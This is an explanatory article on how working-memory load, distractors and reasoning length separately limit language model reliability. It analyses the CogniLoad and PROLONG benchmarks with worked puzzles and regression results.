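# Working-memory load and reasoning length as separate limits on language model reliability

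## What memory load, distraction and length mean for a language model

Working-memory load and reasoning length are two limits on how reliably a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a problem. Working-memory load is the amount of information the model must hold or update at once to take the next step correctly. Reasoning length is how long the working runs, measured either by the steps the problem needs or by the text the model writes while solving it. Distraction can also cause errors, when irrelevant text in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer. All three tend to increase as tasks get longer, so one can seldom tell from a wrong answer at the end of a long task which of them caused it.

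### How a language model works through a problem

A language model produces text one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal roughly 75 English words. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and its size in tokens is the input length. The prompt and response together must fit into the context window, which holds up to a million tokens in current Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's documentation also calls the window a "working memory", which can be confused with working-memory load. The window limits how much text fits, whereas load is how much of that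 text the model uses in a single step.

Most leading models are transformers, whose central mechanism is attention. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) explains that, roughly, the model scores every earlier position in the text, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the contents of those positions in those proportions. A larger share for one position therefore leaves less for the rest.

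A model can answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. Writing out the steps is called chain-of-thought reasoning, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits it with substantial gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, with no change to the model itself. Developers now routinely train reasoning models to work this way. The text such a model writes before its answer consists of reasoning tokens, and OpenAI reports anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per problem. These tokens count against the output budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write, so a model can exhaust the budget before any visible answer appears. A grader may then record a failure that has little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

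Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Longer reasoning uses more of it, as does sampling many complete answers to the same question and comparing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to extra test-time compute and to refinements after the main stage of training, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger and training them on more data.

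### Cognitive load theory

The vocabulary of load comes from educational psychology, where John Sweller gave cognitive load theory its first full description in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). The theory starts from the fact that human working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time and soon loses them. Sweller doubted that pupils learn well by solving conventional problems. Suppose a pupil is asked how far a car has travelled if it accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute and reaches 2 km per minute. A novice keeps comparing the current state of the solution with the goal and looking for a formula that narrows the gap. That search takes up capacity the novice needs for learning the general pattern, or schema. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas use this example in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019). They explain that asking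 pupils instead to calculate as many quantities as they can removes most of the load, because there is no goal to compare against.

In 1998 the same three psychologists divided cognitive load into three kinds:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, above all from how many elements a learner must consider in relation to one another. *What does germane load mean?* offers a list of chemical symbols as material with little such interaction. The learner's knowledge matters too. A practised reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while a child learning to read faces a row of squiggles that only make sense together.
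- Extraneous load comes from the way a lesson presents the material. *Evidence-based teaching* gives the case of a figure that places an image far from the text belonging to it, so that the learner spends effort on putting the two together.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into learning itself, that is, into building schemas that later count as single elements.

Psychologists have argued about the third kind, germane load, ever since. In the 1998 version of the theory, the loads added up, and germane load replaced whatever extraneous load a better lesson removed, so total load should have stayed the same. Numerous experiments found that it fell. By 2019 Sweller and colleagues had changed the theory so that germane load no longer adds to the total and instead describes working-memory resources moving from extraneous activity to the material. Kalyuga (2011) had already gone further, arguing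 that germane load is intrinsic load under another name, and that theorists had introduced it without any experimental result that required it. Usage remains split. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* adopts a model with two loads, while *Evidence-based teaching* keeps three.

Two of the three kinds of load carry over to language models fairly well. Intrinsic load corresponds to intrinsic difficulty, which is how many entities, attributes and conditions interact in a single step. Extraneous load corresponds to distractors, which are text in the prompt that the answer does not need. Germane load has no obvious counterpart, because a model does not ordinarily change its weights (the numbers set by training) while it answers. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025), a puzzle benchmark, substitutes task length for germane load and calls this an abstraction.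 Length is worth measuring, but psychologists did not use "germane load" to mean a long run of easy steps. Plainer terms are step count, for the operations a solver must carry out one after another, and reasoning tokens, for what the model writes while doing so. The two are separate measures because a model may write ten tokens or a thousand for the same step.

### Where the analogy breaks

A language model's failures look like memory failures, even though the model has access to the whole prompt at every step. Gong gave 15 models the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory in which the subject watches a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Performance fell as N grew, as it does in people. The errors clustered on lures, which match a letter next to the one N places back. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79%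 of lures but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

The whole sequence was still in the models' input, so Gong examined their internal activations. A simple classifier trained on these activations could tell true matches from lures almost perfectly, and it identified 95% of the lures that the median model had mistaken for matches at N = 2. The activations contained the information, but the models made little use of it in their decisions. Gong then partly erased the identity of the competing letters from the activations, and performance improved in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. This requires already knowing which letter is the right one, so it helps explain the errors but can't correct them in ordinary use. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, with at most 14 billion parameters, and in the main experiments they answered without written reasoning.

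Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, reached a similar conclusion with a task closer to everyday use, in which a prompt repeatedly reassigns a variable and the model must give its current value. In 331 of its 333 errors, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave an out-of-date value of the right variable. It was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length without reassignments. Here too, a classifier could usually recover the correct value from the model's internal state when the answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues found that attention favoured old values, whereas Gong found attention on the right letter in most missed matches and attributed the errors to interference from other letters. These findings differ less than they seem to, because when Gong's models accepted a lure, a neighbouring line had nearly always drawn more attention than the correct one.

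The limit is therefore in how models select, combine and update information that remains available to them. When models and people both fail, they can make different kinds of errors. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) examined recall of digit sequences under a condition that made the models' memory spans more like people's. Of the models' wrong answers, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically reproduced the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle.

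Outright forgetting happens in commercial products. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary omits unless someone supplies it again. An experiment that keeps everything relevant in the prompt rules out this kind of forgetting as a cause of errors.

### A puzzle about hats

A small puzzle makes the quantities concrete. Anna wears a red hat and Ben wears a blue one. Four updates follow:

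1. If Ben's hat is blue, Anna puts on a green hat, otherwise a white one.
2. If Anna's hat is green, Ben puts on a yellow hat, otherwise a black one.
3. If Ben's hat is black, Anna puts on a red hat, otherwise a blue one.
4. If Anna's hat is blue, Ben puts on a white hat, otherwise a green one.

The question is what colour Ben's hat is now. Anna's hat changes to green, Ben's to yellow, Anna's to blue and Ben's to white, so the answer is white. The step count is four because each update depends on the result of the previous one. A solver who works forwards must track two colours and check one condition at a time. The puzzle has no distractors and is about 100 tokens long.

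Each step becomes harder if Carla and Dev join Anna and Ben, and a typical update reads "If Ben's hat is blue and Carla's is green, Anna puts on a yellow hat and Dev a black one; otherwise Anna and Dev swap hats." There are still four updates, all relevant to the answer, but intrinsic difficulty has increased, and working-memory load with it. With six possible colours, two people can be in 36 different states and four people in 1,296. The input is also longer because the sentences are longer, and a model that notes everybody's hat after each update writes twice as many colours. The extra people matter only because the updates link them to the others. If no update mentioned Carla's hat, she would be a distractor.

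Suppose instead that the original puzzle gains twelve updates about Ed and Fay, two strangers whose hats never affect Anna's or Ben's. The step count stays at four, but the share of irrelevant updates rises from zero to three quarters and the input more than triples. The load depends on the solver. A solver that ignores Ed and Fay still tracks two colours, while one that works through every line tracks four and carries out sixteen operations. Replacing needed updates with irrelevant ones would keep the input short but lower the step count.

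In the last variant, Anna and Ben keep changing hats, through sixteen updates that all matter. The number of steps quadruples, while the number of current colours stays at two. The input also grows, and the reasoning tokens probably do too. The prompt and the model's notes now contain eight out-of-date hats for each person instead of two. Out-of-date values like these competed with the current ones and caused errors in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, so a change meant to lengthen the chain can also make each step harder to get right.

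| Version | Hats to keep straight | Conditions per update | Updates that matter | Irrelevant updates | Input in tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| More people and conditions | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 160 |
| More irrelevant updates | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 360 |
| More updates in all | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 340 |

### Confounds, factorial designs and interactions

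A confound is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could explain the result equally well. When a tester goes from four needed updates to sixteen, the input also grows from 100 tokens to 340, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. The version with Ed and Fay has 360 tokens but only four steps. If a model solves that puzzle and fails the one with 340 tokens and sixteen steps, input length alone cannot be the reason. The remaining possible causes are the step count and the out-of-date hats that came with it.

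The first experiment in *Unable to Forget* (2025) measured how well models retrieve the latest value of a key, a label whose value the prompt repeatedly updates. Accuracy declined in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per key, but each update also lengthened the input, so the experiment could not separate interference from input length. A follow-up experiment held input length constant by fixing the number of keys and the updates per key, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. The paper concludes that interference reduces accuracy independently of input length.

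A fall in accuracy as a test gets longer is therefore weak evidence about causes. For example, if hat puzzles have 4, 16, 64 and 256 updates, half of them irrelevant, then the necessary steps, irrelevant updates and out-of-date hats all quadruple from one puzzle to the next. The input grows almost as fast, and the longest puzzles may also exhaust the output budget. Any of these could lower accuracy, and the accuracy curve would look much the same in each case.

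A factorial design separates these factors by testing every combination of their levels. With two or four people, zero or twelve irrelevant updates, and four or sixteen needed ones, there are eight kinds of puzzle, and the tester can compare two people with four while keeping the other two settings equal. Input length is still a confound because it depends on these settings, ranging from about 100 to about 800 tokens across the eight kinds. Separating its effect as well requires neutral padding, which is itself irrelevant text.

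The design also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose per-step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly given the state before it, is 99% for updates with two people and 95% for updates with four, and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Over four updates, the model solves 96% of the two-person puzzles (0.99 to the fourth power) and 81% of the four-person ones. Over sixteen updates, it solves 85% and 44%. Adding two people therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points in the short puzzles and 41 in the long ones, even though per-step accuracy doesn't change with length. Testing only short puzzles would make the number of people look like a minor factor, while averaging over both lengths would give a drop of 28 points, which is too large for the short puzzles and too small for the long ones.

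## A puzzle that varies difficulty, distractors and length separately

CogniLoad is a much larger factorial experiment of this kind. Kaiser and colleagues wrote a program that generates logic puzzles, with separate settings for the difficulty of each update, the number of updates and the share of updates that matter. They released it in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their abstract, they call length "a dominant constraint" on accuracy. That holds for the strongest models over the lengths tested. For many smaller models, difficulty lowers accuracy as much as length does, or more, and part of the apparent effect of length comes from a cap on how much the models could write.

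### How the generator writes a puzzle

Each puzzle has a cast of people and a set of attributes, which the program draws from twelve: hair colour, the colours of six items of clothing, location, and what a person most recently ate, watched, read and listened to. The text starts with everyone's initial state, followed by N updates that change it one after another. The last line is a question about one attribute of one person, the "person of interest".

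Each update applies to everyone with certain attributes. For every person p, if p meets conditions 1 to k, then m of p's attributes take the stated new values. The conditions refer to the state when the update comes up, so the order of updates matters. An update is relevant if the person of interest meets all of its conditions at that point, and irrelevant otherwise. The program must check the relevance of each update it writes to keep the share of relevant updates at the intended level. It can do so because it tracks the true state, which also gives it the correct answer.

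Irrelevant updates have the same form as relevant ones. In the hat puzzle, a solver could skip Ed and Fay by name, but here it must compare each update with the person's current attributes before discarding it.

Three parameters control the result:

- Intrinsic difficulty, d, is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. A higher d brings more people, more attributes and more clauses.
- Length, N, is the total number of updates: 20, 50, 100 or 250.
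- The needle-to-hay ratio, ρ (rho), is the percentage of updates that are relevant: 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 95. The abstract by Kaiser and colleagues calls ρ a "distractor-to-signal ratio", which is misleading, since a higher ρ means fewer distractors.

### A short puzzle worked by hand

The following puzzle uses CogniLoad's pattern but is far shorter than any in the benchmark. Paul wears blue socks and last ate pizza. Mary wears green socks and last ate sushi.

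1. Anyone in blue socks who last ate pizza changes into red socks.
2. Anyone in green socks who last ate sushi eats a taco.
3. Anyone in red socks who last ate pizza eats a burger.
4. Anyone in green socks who last ate a taco changes into blue socks and eats a burger.
5. Anyone in red socks who last ate a burger changes into green socks and eats sushi.
6. Anyone in blue socks who last ate a burger changes into red socks.

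What colour are Paul's socks?

| After update | Does it apply to Paul? | Paul | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | blue, pizza | green, sushi |
| 1 | yes | red, pizza | green, sushi |
| 2 | no | red, pizza | green, taco |
| 3 | yes | red, burger | green, taco |
| 4 | no | red, burger | blue, burger |
| 5 | yes | green, sushi | blue, burger |
| 6 | no | green, sushi | red, burger |

The answer is green, and ρ is 50% because three of the six updates apply to Paul. Update 3 changes only Paul's last meal, which the question doesn't mention, but a solver that skips it will wrongly conclude that update 5 doesn't apply and answer red. Order also matters, because Paul's final state matches the one update 2 describes, but he reaches it four updates too late for update 2 to apply.

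Mary never affects Paul, because an update's conditions concern the same person it changes. An ideal solver can therefore ignore everyone except the person of interest. *Beyond Accuracy*, a follow-up study by Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), uses such a solver to define a puzzle's workload as the number of conditions in all the updates plus the number of changes in the relevant ones. Paul's puzzle has twelve conditions and four relevant changes, so its workload is 16. A solver that also follows Mary does exactly twice as much work.

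### Twenty-two models and 140 settings

Five difficulties, four lengths and seven ratios make 140 settings. Kaiser and colleagues ran 13 open models on 100 puzzles per setting, or 14,000 puzzles each. They ran nine other models on ten puzzles per setting, or 1,400 each: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and DeepSeek-R1. All 22 were reasoning models, and the GPT-5 models ran at "medium" reasoning effort.

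Ten puzzles are far too few to judge any one setting, so the results are mostly averages across settings. For example, the accuracy for N = 250 pools all difficulties and ratios at that length, which gives 350 puzzles for GPT-5 and 3,500 for an open model.

The prompt and response together could use at most 32,768 tokens. In a puzzle with 250 updates, that leaves 131 tokens per update, including the text of the update, compared with 1,638 in the shortest puzzles. A model that exceeded the limit failed the puzzle.

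### Accuracy by length and by difficulty

Accuracy fell along both dimensions for nearly every model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that six of them solved, averaged over the other settings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1, and the Qwen3 models come from Alibaba.

| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
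|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 76 | 100 | 94 | 82 |
| o3 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 96 | 90 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 82 | 21 | 95 | 72 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89 | 66 | 48 | 27 | 82 | 54 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82 | 55 | 38 | 26 | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 33 | 19 | 11 |

Only GPT-5 and o3 solved more than half of the longest puzzles. The next best, GPT-5 mini, solved 44%. For most of the open models, accuracy fell most between 20 and 50 updates, while GPT-5 and o3 barely declined until somewhere between 100 and 250. GPT-5 solved 76% of the longest puzzles, which corresponds to only about one error per thousand updates if errors are independent.

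By d = 5, twelve of the 22 models had fallen below 50%. The decline with difficulty was gentler at the top of the scale, and two mid-sized models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, did slightly better at d = 3 than at d = 1. QwQ-32B rose from 62% to 69%. With 2,800 puzzles at each level, a jump that large is unlikely to be chance, so a higher d does not make the puzzles harder for every model.

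### Why the middle of the distractor range is worst

For many models, accuracy followed a U-shape as the share of relevant updates increased, and was lowest when roughly 25–50% of updates were relevant. GPT-5 fell from 97% at the lowest ρ to 89%, then rose to 91%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B started at 61% and ended slightly higher, at 64%. Some models ended much higher than they started, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which went from 38% to 53%. EXAONE-Deep-32B fell overall, from 47% to 32%.

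Kaiser and colleagues attribute the U-shape to two competing effects. With N fixed, a higher ρ leaves fewer distractors to rule out but more changes to carry out. In a puzzle of 100 updates, raising ρ from 5% to 25% multiplies the relevant updates by five but removes only about a fifth of the distractors. Raising it from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the distractors and adds only about a quarter to the relevant updates. If difficulty depends on these proportional changes, raising ρ should make the puzzle harder at the low end and easier at the high end, which could explain why it is hardest in the middle.

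The shape of the curve also depended on difficulty and length. It was nearly flat for the easiest puzzles, and the dip deepened as d rose. The curve flattened again as the puzzles got longer. At 250 updates, most models' accuracy was much lower and either stayed flat or rose gently with ρ.

These results cover one type of distractor, an update that does not affect the person of interest. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five ways a problem's presentation can add load.

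### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

A scoring program found the last sentence about the person of interest in each response and compared the attribute there with the correct one. Most failures were wrong values, such as red socks instead of green. At 250 updates, these made up 98% of Qwen3-32B's failures. Small models also failed in other ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave no usable value in 605 of its 3,500 longest puzzles, often because it answered that they were unsolvable, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, increasingly failed to use the required answer format.

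Kaiser and colleagues classify the wrong values as state-tracking mistakes. That is a reasonable guess, but the scorer checks only the end of the response, and a missed update, a misread condition and a distractor applied by mistake can all produce the same wrong colour.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, failed mostly by hitting the token cap. Of its 350 runs at N = 250, 268 hit the cap, ten ended in a wrong answer and 72 were correct. Its score of 21% therefore mostly reflects how much it writes. Among the runs that finished, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5 and 73% for o3. This comparison favors Gemini because the runs that finished were probably the easier ones, but a model that had lost track of the puzzle would be unlikely to do so well. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with 280 of 350 runs hitting the cap.

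In the follow-up, Kaiser and colleagues made this separation systematic by splitting accuracy into the share of runs that finish and the share of finished runs that are correct. Most of the weaker models finished and got the answer wrong. The two larger Gemini models were usually right when they finished, but often did not finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 14,416 tokens per puzzle on average, more than twice as many as GPT-5 (6,897) or o3 (5,869). Kaiser and colleagues kept the 32,768-token cap and note that a larger one could change these results.

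A higher cap would not let every unfinished run finish. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B hit the cap in 749 of its 3,500 runs on the shortest puzzles, where the cap left plenty of room. The follow-up found heavy repetition in the cut-off responses of several open models, which suggests that they were no longer making progress.

### One regression per model

To compare models, Kaiser and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each one's results. Such a regression predicts the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The unit is the logit. Zero logits means 50% accuracy, 2 logits 88%, and −2 logits 12%. The formula is:

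log-odds = b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·log₁₀(N) + b₃·ρ + b₄·ρ²

ρ runs from 0 to 1. The squared term allows the curve to be U-shaped, and including it significantly improved the fit for 18 of the 22 models. The coefficients for difficulty and length were negative and statistically significant for every model.

The paper derives three thresholds from each fit. Each is the value of one parameter at which predicted accuracy crosses 50% while the others stay at their averages. For o3 the coefficients are 12.83, −0.22, −4.26, −2.72 and 2.07. With d at its average of 5.2 and ρ at 0.5, the terms other than length add up to 10.84. Predicted accuracy is 50% when the length term cancels this sum, at log₁₀(N) = 10.84 / 4.26 = 2.54, or N of about 350. The paper gives 357, and rounding in the coefficients explains the difference. The length threshold is 383 updates for GPT-5, 164 for GPT-5 mini, 153 for Gemini 2.5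 Pro, 70 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 31 for Qwen3-8B.

These figures are useful summaries, but the thresholds for the best models lie outside the tested range. No puzzle had more than 250 updates, and o3's difficulty threshold of 19 is nearly double the highest d tested, so both the length and difficulty thresholds are valid only if the curve keeps the same shape beyond that range.

The distractor threshold has a worse problem. The paper defines it as the minimum share of relevant updates a model needs to maintain 50% accuracy, so a low value is meant to indicate robustness. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the lowest value, 0.16, but its fitted accuracy drops below 50% as the share rises past that point and stays below 50% for every higher share. For this model, 0.16 is therefore the maximum share that maintains 50% accuracy, and the apparent robustness is an artefact of the U-shaped curve.

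### Whether length dominates

Comparing the coefficients directly does not show which factor matters most, because one is per unit of d and the other per tenfold increase in N. Multiplying each by the range tested puts them on the same scale. Difficulty runs from 1 to 10, a range of 9, and length from 20 to 250, a range of 1.10 in base-10 logarithms. Across the full range, difficulty lowers o3's accuracy by about 2.0 logits and length lowers it by about 4.7. For Qwen3-1.7B, difficulty has the larger effect, at 1.5 logits compared with 0.5 for length.

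| Model | Cost of d from 1 to 10 | Cost of N from 20 to 250 | Cost of N from 20 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.7 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

By this measure, length lowers performance more than difficulty does in 13 of the 22 models and less in the other nine. In four models, the two effects are within 0.2 logits. The models in which length clearly has the larger effect are mostly the strong ones.

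A floor effect explains part of this contrast. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 27% of the puzzles at the shortest length, and guessing among ten colours would get 10%, so its accuracy could not fall much further on longer puzzles. Its small length coefficient does not mean that it copes well with them. Kaiser says in UiT's news article about the research, *What affects chatbots' ability to solve logical problems?*, that smaller models tended to struggle sooner as puzzles grew, which fits the raw accuracies. Length would probably have looked more important for the small models too if the benchmark had included puzzles of five or ten updates.

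The ranking also depends on the maximum length used, and nothing about the task makes 250 updates the natural counterpart of d = 10. The last column of the table applies the same coefficients to puzzles of 20 to 100 updates. Over that range, length outweighs difficulty in only seven models, and the two are practically equal for GPT-5.

Expressing the effect of d as an equivalent increase in length avoids choosing an upper limit for N. For o3, raising d from 1 to 10 has the same effect as making the puzzle 2.9 times as long, so a puzzle of 60 very complicated updates is about as hard as one of 170 simple ones. The factor is 4.9 for GPT-5 and 6.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. For Qwen3-1.7B it is around 2,000, which mainly reflects how flat that model's length curve is.

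Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest length effect in the table, 10 logits, but this comes largely from the token cap. Among the runs that finished, accuracy fell from 99% at 20 updates to 88% at 250. When unfinished runs are included, accuracy at 250 updates was 21%.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports that going from 20 to 250 updates cut the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens by roughly 70–90% for most models, a larger effect than that of difficulty or distractors. The measure is useful for estimating costs, but the drop is weak evidence about whether length makes models unreliable, because longer puzzles require more writing. A solver that never made a mistake and wrote the same amount for every update would show a drop of 92%, because it would write 12.5 times as much for each answer.

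### Difficulty and length together

The main regression adds the effects of difficulty and length. For the conference version, Kaiser and colleagues also tested for interactions. In 17 of the 22 models, the effects of difficulty and length were super-additive, so long, complex puzzles lowered accuracy by more than the two separate effects combined. Difficulty also made distractors more harmful. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interactions, which the researchers take as a sign of "near-separable processing". The other main results did not change from the 2025 version.

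Accumulating errors can produce super-additivity even when a model handles each step as well in a long puzzle as in a short one. In the hat example, per-step accuracies were constant at 99% and 95%, but the gap in overall accuracy, measured in log-odds, grew from 1.7 logits over four updates to 2.0 over sixteen. Showing that length degrades the steps themselves therefore requires measuring per-step accuracy.

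A modest interaction could also have gone undetected in GPT-5 and o3, because both ran on the smaller set of 1,400 puzzles, where GPT-5 failed only 105 times and o3 147 times. Still, the small set was enough to detect an interaction in some models. Only 13 models ran on the large set, so at least four of the 17 that showed an interaction must have run on the small one.

Even if the two effects do add up exactly in log-odds, they compound in the terms that matter to a user. With half the updates relevant, the main regression predicts the following accuracies for o3:

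| | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 20 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| N = 250 | 83% | 39% |

Difficulty costs o3 about one percentage point in short puzzles and 43 points in long ones, with no interaction term in the formula.

GPT-5 also hit the token cap mostly on the longest and most difficult puzzles, because length and difficulty both use up tokens. It did so 32 times, always at N = 250 updates, and 29 of those cases had d = 10. The benchmark contains 70 puzzles with both settings at their maximum, so GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 41% of them.

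### Later models

The follow-up added three models to the original 22. GPT-5 and o3 still scored 92% and 89% overall. They and the Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. In the UiT article, Kaiser says the findings show "how far away even today's AI models are from achieving AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That is too much to conclude from one kind of puzzle under a fixed token cap, especially since GPT-5 solved 96% of the puzzles with 100 updates. The differences between the factors are more durable than the scores, and the generator can produce new or longer puzzles for newer models.

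### What each setting really changes

CogniLoad's three parameters vary independently of one another, but each of them changes several things at once.

A higher d means more people, more attributes and more clauses. Extra clauses make more work for any solver, and extra attributes can too, since any of them may decide whether a later update applies. Extra people add work only for a solver that tracks everyone, because the ideal solver tracks just one person. For a model that ignores the others, much of the added "intrinsic" difficulty is really distraction. The accuracy curve for d doesn't show which of these additions lowered accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many items a model can keep track of.

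N is not a pure step count either. At ρ = 5%, only about a dozen of a puzzle's 250 updates change the person of interest, but the solver still has to check them all. Each extra update also lengthens the input. In the public dataset from Kaiser and colleagues, the file for N = 250 is eleven times the size of the file for N = 20, although both files include metadata as well as puzzles. As in the hat puzzle, more updates require more reasoning tokens and leave behind more out-of-date values.

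At N = 250, raising ρ from 5% to 95% increases the number of relevant updates from about 12 to about 238, yet most models' accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. It should have collapsed if the number of actual changes drove the errors. For the weakest models, this may only mean that they were already failing, but GPT-5 and o3 were accurate enough for a large drop to be possible, and they also improved a little at high ρ. It seems that checking an update reduces accuracy about as much as applying one, or that having fewer distractors roughly offsets the extra changes.

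The existing grid allows a cleaner test. Three of its settings contain 25 relevant updates: N = 50 with ρ at 50%, N = 100 with ρ at 25%, and N = 250 with ρ at 10%. Across these settings, the number of distractors rises from 25 to 75 to 225, so extra relevant updates could not explain a fall in accuracy. A second series uses the same N = 50 setting, then N = 100 with ρ at 75% and N = 250 with ρ at 90%. It holds the distractors at 25 while the relevant updates rise from 25 to 75 to 225. Comparing the two series would show whether an additional relevant update lowers accuracy more than an additional distractor does. Input length would still grow in both series, by about the same amount.

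## Separating the depth of a deduction from the length of its input

The depth of a deduction is the number of steps in its longest chain, where each step needs the result of the one before. Deeper deductions usually have longer inputs, because each step uses a fact or rule that the prompt must contain. In the puzzles by Kaiser and colleagues, each additional update also made the text longer. Most studies that vary depth and input length separately find that increasing either one lowers accuracy, and that neither effect accounts for the other.

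*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) illustrates a deduction with an office policy. Employees may use a system if they have approval for it and have completed security training. Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee. A background check counts as verification, and proof of identity counts as a background check. Alice has completed the training and proved her identity, and the HR portal is an authorised system. Showing that Alice may use the portal takes four rules in a row, so the depth is four. Adding a fifth rule to this chain would make the deduction deeper and the prompt longer.

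Branching makes the prompt grow much faster than the depth. If every rule had two conditions and each condition needed its own rule, a deduction of depth 4 would take 15 rules and one of depth 10 would take 1,023.

Some benchmarks tie the factors together even more tightly. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), a question that links N facts comes with N misleading chains of text, so the questions with the most steps are also the most cluttered. In the earlier *GSM-Infinite* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried to control the factors separately, using a program that writes school arithmetic problems of any size and lengthens them by adding quantities that the answer doesn't need. All ten models they tested on long prompts did worse at 32,000 tokens than at 8,000, but the longer problems also had more distractors, and problems with many operations needed long prompts even without them.

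### How PROLONG builds its proofs

PROLONG, a benchmark by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, consists of Prolog programs, which are made up of facts and if-then rules. A generator starts from a claim to prove and writes a rule for it, usually with two or three conditions. It then writes a rule for each condition, and so on until it reaches plain facts. At least one branch reaches the full depth, while the others stop at random levels. No claim has more than one rule, so a solver never has to abandon one rule and try another. Finally, the generator shuffles the facts and rules.

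Each program comes with two queries, one provable and one not. For the unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for a different set of objects and alters one fact so that the proof fails there. Both queries concern the same program, so a model can't infer the answer from the program's length. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar precaution, balancing unprovable queries by the search depth they require so that a model can't use depth as a cue.

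Depth greatly understates the work in PROLONG. As depth little more than doubles, from 10 to 22, the median program grows 25-fold, from 95 rules to about 2,400, and the prompt grows from 2,500 tokens to 62,000. Every rule is necessary for the proof, but half of the facts belong to the other query, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe all the rules and facts as necessary.

### Why models answer "unprovable"

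Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models from early 2026 on 2,400 queries, with output budgets of 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the three Qwen models. All eight were nearly perfect on the shallowest programs. Beyond depth 10, most approached the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, then fell steeply and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5's accuracy held up until depth 16 and was 67% at depth 20, the score a solver would get by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest.

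As the programs grew, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not the query was provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency to a lesser degree. The two Qwen3.5 models failed mainly by running out of tokens before they answered, even at depth 10.

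Even when the models correctly rejected a query, they often gave the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22, but the summaries of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others it claimed that something was unsupported when the program does support it, and in the rest it gave a vague argument or none. DeepSeek identified the missing fact in 11% of its correct rejections. When either model wrongly rejected a provable query, it typically claimed that a fact was missing when it was in the prompt.

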